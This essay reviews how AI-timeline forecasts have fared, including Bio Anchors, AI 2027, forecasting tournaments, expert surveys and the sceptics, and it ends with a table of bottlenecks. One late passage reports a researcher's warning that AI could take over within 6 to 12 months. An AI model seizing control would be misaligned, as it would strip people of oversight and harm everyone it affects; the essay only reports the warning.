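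*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, argues that growth rates were the easy part to forecast and that Cotra got the hard part, the amount of compute AGI requires, seriously wrong. Nobody can check her compute estimate yet, because no system has met her definition. But the reply is right that the anchors deserve little credit. Alexander finds that the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out, and admits that this may have been luck.

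Eliezer Yudkowsky had also criticised the report, partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. He was right that 2050 was probably too late, but no such approach has appeared. Instead, deep learning has so far produced results sooner than Cotra expected.

### AI 2027 at three-quarters speed

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described runaway AI progress in 2027 and gave figures for the months before it. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, so they gave superintelligence less than an even chance of arriving by then.

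In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

The results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
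- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The total depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. A plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75% in February, and the median was 84%, so the choice of method changes the total about as much as the later data did. They also graded their own work, although they published the spreadsheet. The scenario's end-of-2027 events would happen in mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or around the end of 2028 at 75%.

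The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd estimates that overall progress has nevertheless been only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress, but most other forecasts underestimated it by much more.

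### Mathematics early, hydrogen late

The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's first 38 questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One burst of progress could have raised all four results, so the four misses are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

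The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000, but the actual amount was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Two technologies are a small sample, and funding and politics affect both, but someone who believed in an interaction limit would have predicted these results.

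A simple rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters, and their pooled forecasts didn't beat it either. This supports extrapolating trends over a couple of years, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly. It is weaker evidence about a forecast for 2045.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey made early in 2025. The median forecast for the year-end score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, but 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, so they did not always underestimate AI progress in 2025.

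Several forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have so far proved too cautious. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of one expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

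AI company leaders have erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about the Olympiad medal. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction of the end of radiology and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong. Todd finds that the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. That forecast, one of the larger ones, has a year left.

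### What the sceptics predicted

Sceptics have made fewer dated forecasts, so they have had fewer chances to be wrong. Theodore Modis made a clear forecast that the number of transistors per chip would grow at most eightfold, and he was wrong. Todd recounts that in July 2025 the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt forecast the coming advances in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Marcus was proved wrong even faster than Modis, when a Millennium Prize problem was solved fourteen months later.

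Toby Walsh's 2016 forecast of superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years is open until at least 2046. His main claim, that the singularity may never be near, has no date. François Chollet's claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible also has no date, and only an explosion could refute it. A 1.7-fold speed-up at one company is evidence that AI can help improve AI, but Chollet didn't say how much help would count against his claim.

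Kevin Kelly opened his 2008 essay on The Technium by telling readers that they don't have to worry about the singularity "in your lifetime". A child who read that could live into the 2090s, so the forecast can hardly be scored yet. He also made a narrower claim, that experiments on living things would set the pace of medicine however clever the machines were. That has held up well, as the years of testing for Insilico's lung drug show.

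Several newer claims are easier to check:

- Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, wrote on 13 September that AI would not "launch" in the next six months. The deadline is mid-March 2027. Joanna Bryson doesn't define a launch, and she suggests that superintelligence has been under way since people invented writing, so a dispute over the result seems likely.
- Narayanan predicts no sudden break even if AI does every task in most cognitive jobs. Nobody can test this until AI gets that far, although software companies are an encouraging early case for him.
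- The writer Freddie deBoer has bet $5,000 that the American economy will still look normal in three years. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* lists some of his conditions, such as unemployment of no more than 18% and a fall of no more than 35% in professional and business employment from February 2026. These are generous limits. He could win easily even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027.

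The economist John Quiggin has been sceptical for longer than most. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he writes that "like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Taken literally, this means 2046, which is close to the expert medians. But fusion is proverbially always 20 years away, and a forecast can't be tested if its date moves every year. "Superhuman" also needs a definition now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

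*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil, which has held up only in part. The review reported that chipmakers' plans allowed perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. At 18 months per doubling, the industry would have used that up by 2015, but progress continued. Quiggin also observed that progress outside computing had become very slow, with Americans spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. That contrast is still easy to recognise. In the 2026 post, he considers a future in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves other fields largely unaffected, and most of the money spent on data centres is lost. He thinks this looks "a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy. The uneven effect across fields describes 2026 quite well, but the losses are still a prediction, which can be checked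 against the data-centre companies' future accounts.

Williams, a sceptic, concedes that the people who expect superintelligence soon have the better record of forecasting AI capabilities. He points to a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which held up surprisingly well. Williams still doubts this group's views on speed and scale, where there is much less of a record.

### Thirty years to autonomous mathematics

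One recent forecast used the hardware method to reach a sceptical conclusion. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, measure intelligence by how many wrong attempts a system makes before it finds the right answer. Suppose the chance of needing x wrong attempts falls off as

P(x) ∝ 1/x^α

If α is 2 or less, the average number of failures is infinite because a few cases with very many failures dominate it. Between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the system succeeds eventually but unpredictably. Above 3, both are finite, and Zhan and colleagues call this the Autonomous Level.

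They found that α rises slowly with the size of a language model, and extrapolated the trend. For mathematics, law and coding, the extrapolated α reached 3 at about 10¹⁸ parameters, a million times more than the 10¹² they assumed for the largest trainable model. Growing that much takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months per doubling, which gives a date around 2055.

Within two years, AI models far smaller than that had proved some of the most famous open conjectures and were finishing software tasks that take people a week. The paper was badly wrong about when AI could do serious mathematics and programming largely by itself.

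Its formal claim is harder to refute, because a few great proofs don't show that the average number of failures across all of mathematics is finite. Zhan and colleagues looked at how highly a language model ranked a reference answer written by a person, and counted everything it ranked higher as a failure, instead of letting the model keep trying until it succeeded. A model that ranked a different but valid proof higher would score badly. They assumed that this substitution left α unchanged, and acknowledged that they hadn't checked.

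One of their own results suggests a problem with the measure, which put models closer to the next level on competition mathematics than on primary-school sums. The forecast also assumed that progress would come from larger models, at a time when companies were getting large gains by training models to reason.

### What the experts expect now

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as its 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the answers can be compared. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for machines that could take over every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. These shifts of 13 and 48 years are large, but smaller than the 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 survey.

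The method adds uncertainty too. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone, and analysts then had to fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date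 is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40%, and it reaches 50% closer to 2057.

One survey gave 2047 and the other 2050, but they used different panels and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that experts became more cautious after 2023. When the panel answered the same question twice, nine months apart, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

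The panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software tasks. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR reported one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts expected eight hours by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, AI reached roughly eight hours in November 2026. Since the panel was this far off about software, its AGI forecasts may also be too late, although the AGI question covers many jobs where progress is harder to measure.

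The survey also came before METR's report on Anthropic, after which several individual forecasters changed their minds. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, a warning that will be easy to check by November 2027.

People have long suspected that such dates depend more on the forecaster's age than on technology. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates fell around each colleague's seventieth birthday. According to the more general Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the last moment when they could still be alive to see it. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, when he will be 97, fits this pattern fairly well.

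In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 predictions of AI to test the idea that forecasters choose dates near the expected end of their own lives. The idea failed because many people gave dates well before then, and many others well after. A forecaster's age is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a date, and it is not evidence about chips or experiments.

### Scoring the four bottlenecks

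Success on one milestone doesn't guarantee success on the next. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not that an automated researcher would quickly outdo experts in fields where data is hard to collect. The last column of the table therefore gives the milestone for which each bottleneck has been the best guide.

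| Bottleneck | What forecasters expected for 2020–2026 | What happened | Best guide to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cheaper chips and larger budgets would keep making AI more capable | Training compute grew about fivefold a year and AI kept improving, mostly because companies spent more | The earliest date for AI that can do AI research, and the pace after 2028 |
| Algorithms | Cotra: efficiency would improve about 30% a year | It improved about 200% a year, and by late 2026 AI was speeding up some of the work | The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and how quickly superintelligence could follow |
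| Data | High-quality text would run short before 2026; later estimates said 2028 | Progress sped up where computers can check answers, but judgement about research questions stayed weak | Which fields AI masters first, and the delay before it beats top experts in all of them |
| Sensing and acting | Fast progress in simulations and slow progress in laboratories, clinics and factories | AI transformed mathematics and coding, while drug trials still took years and economic growth stayed ordinary | Visible change in medicine, industry and the wider economy |
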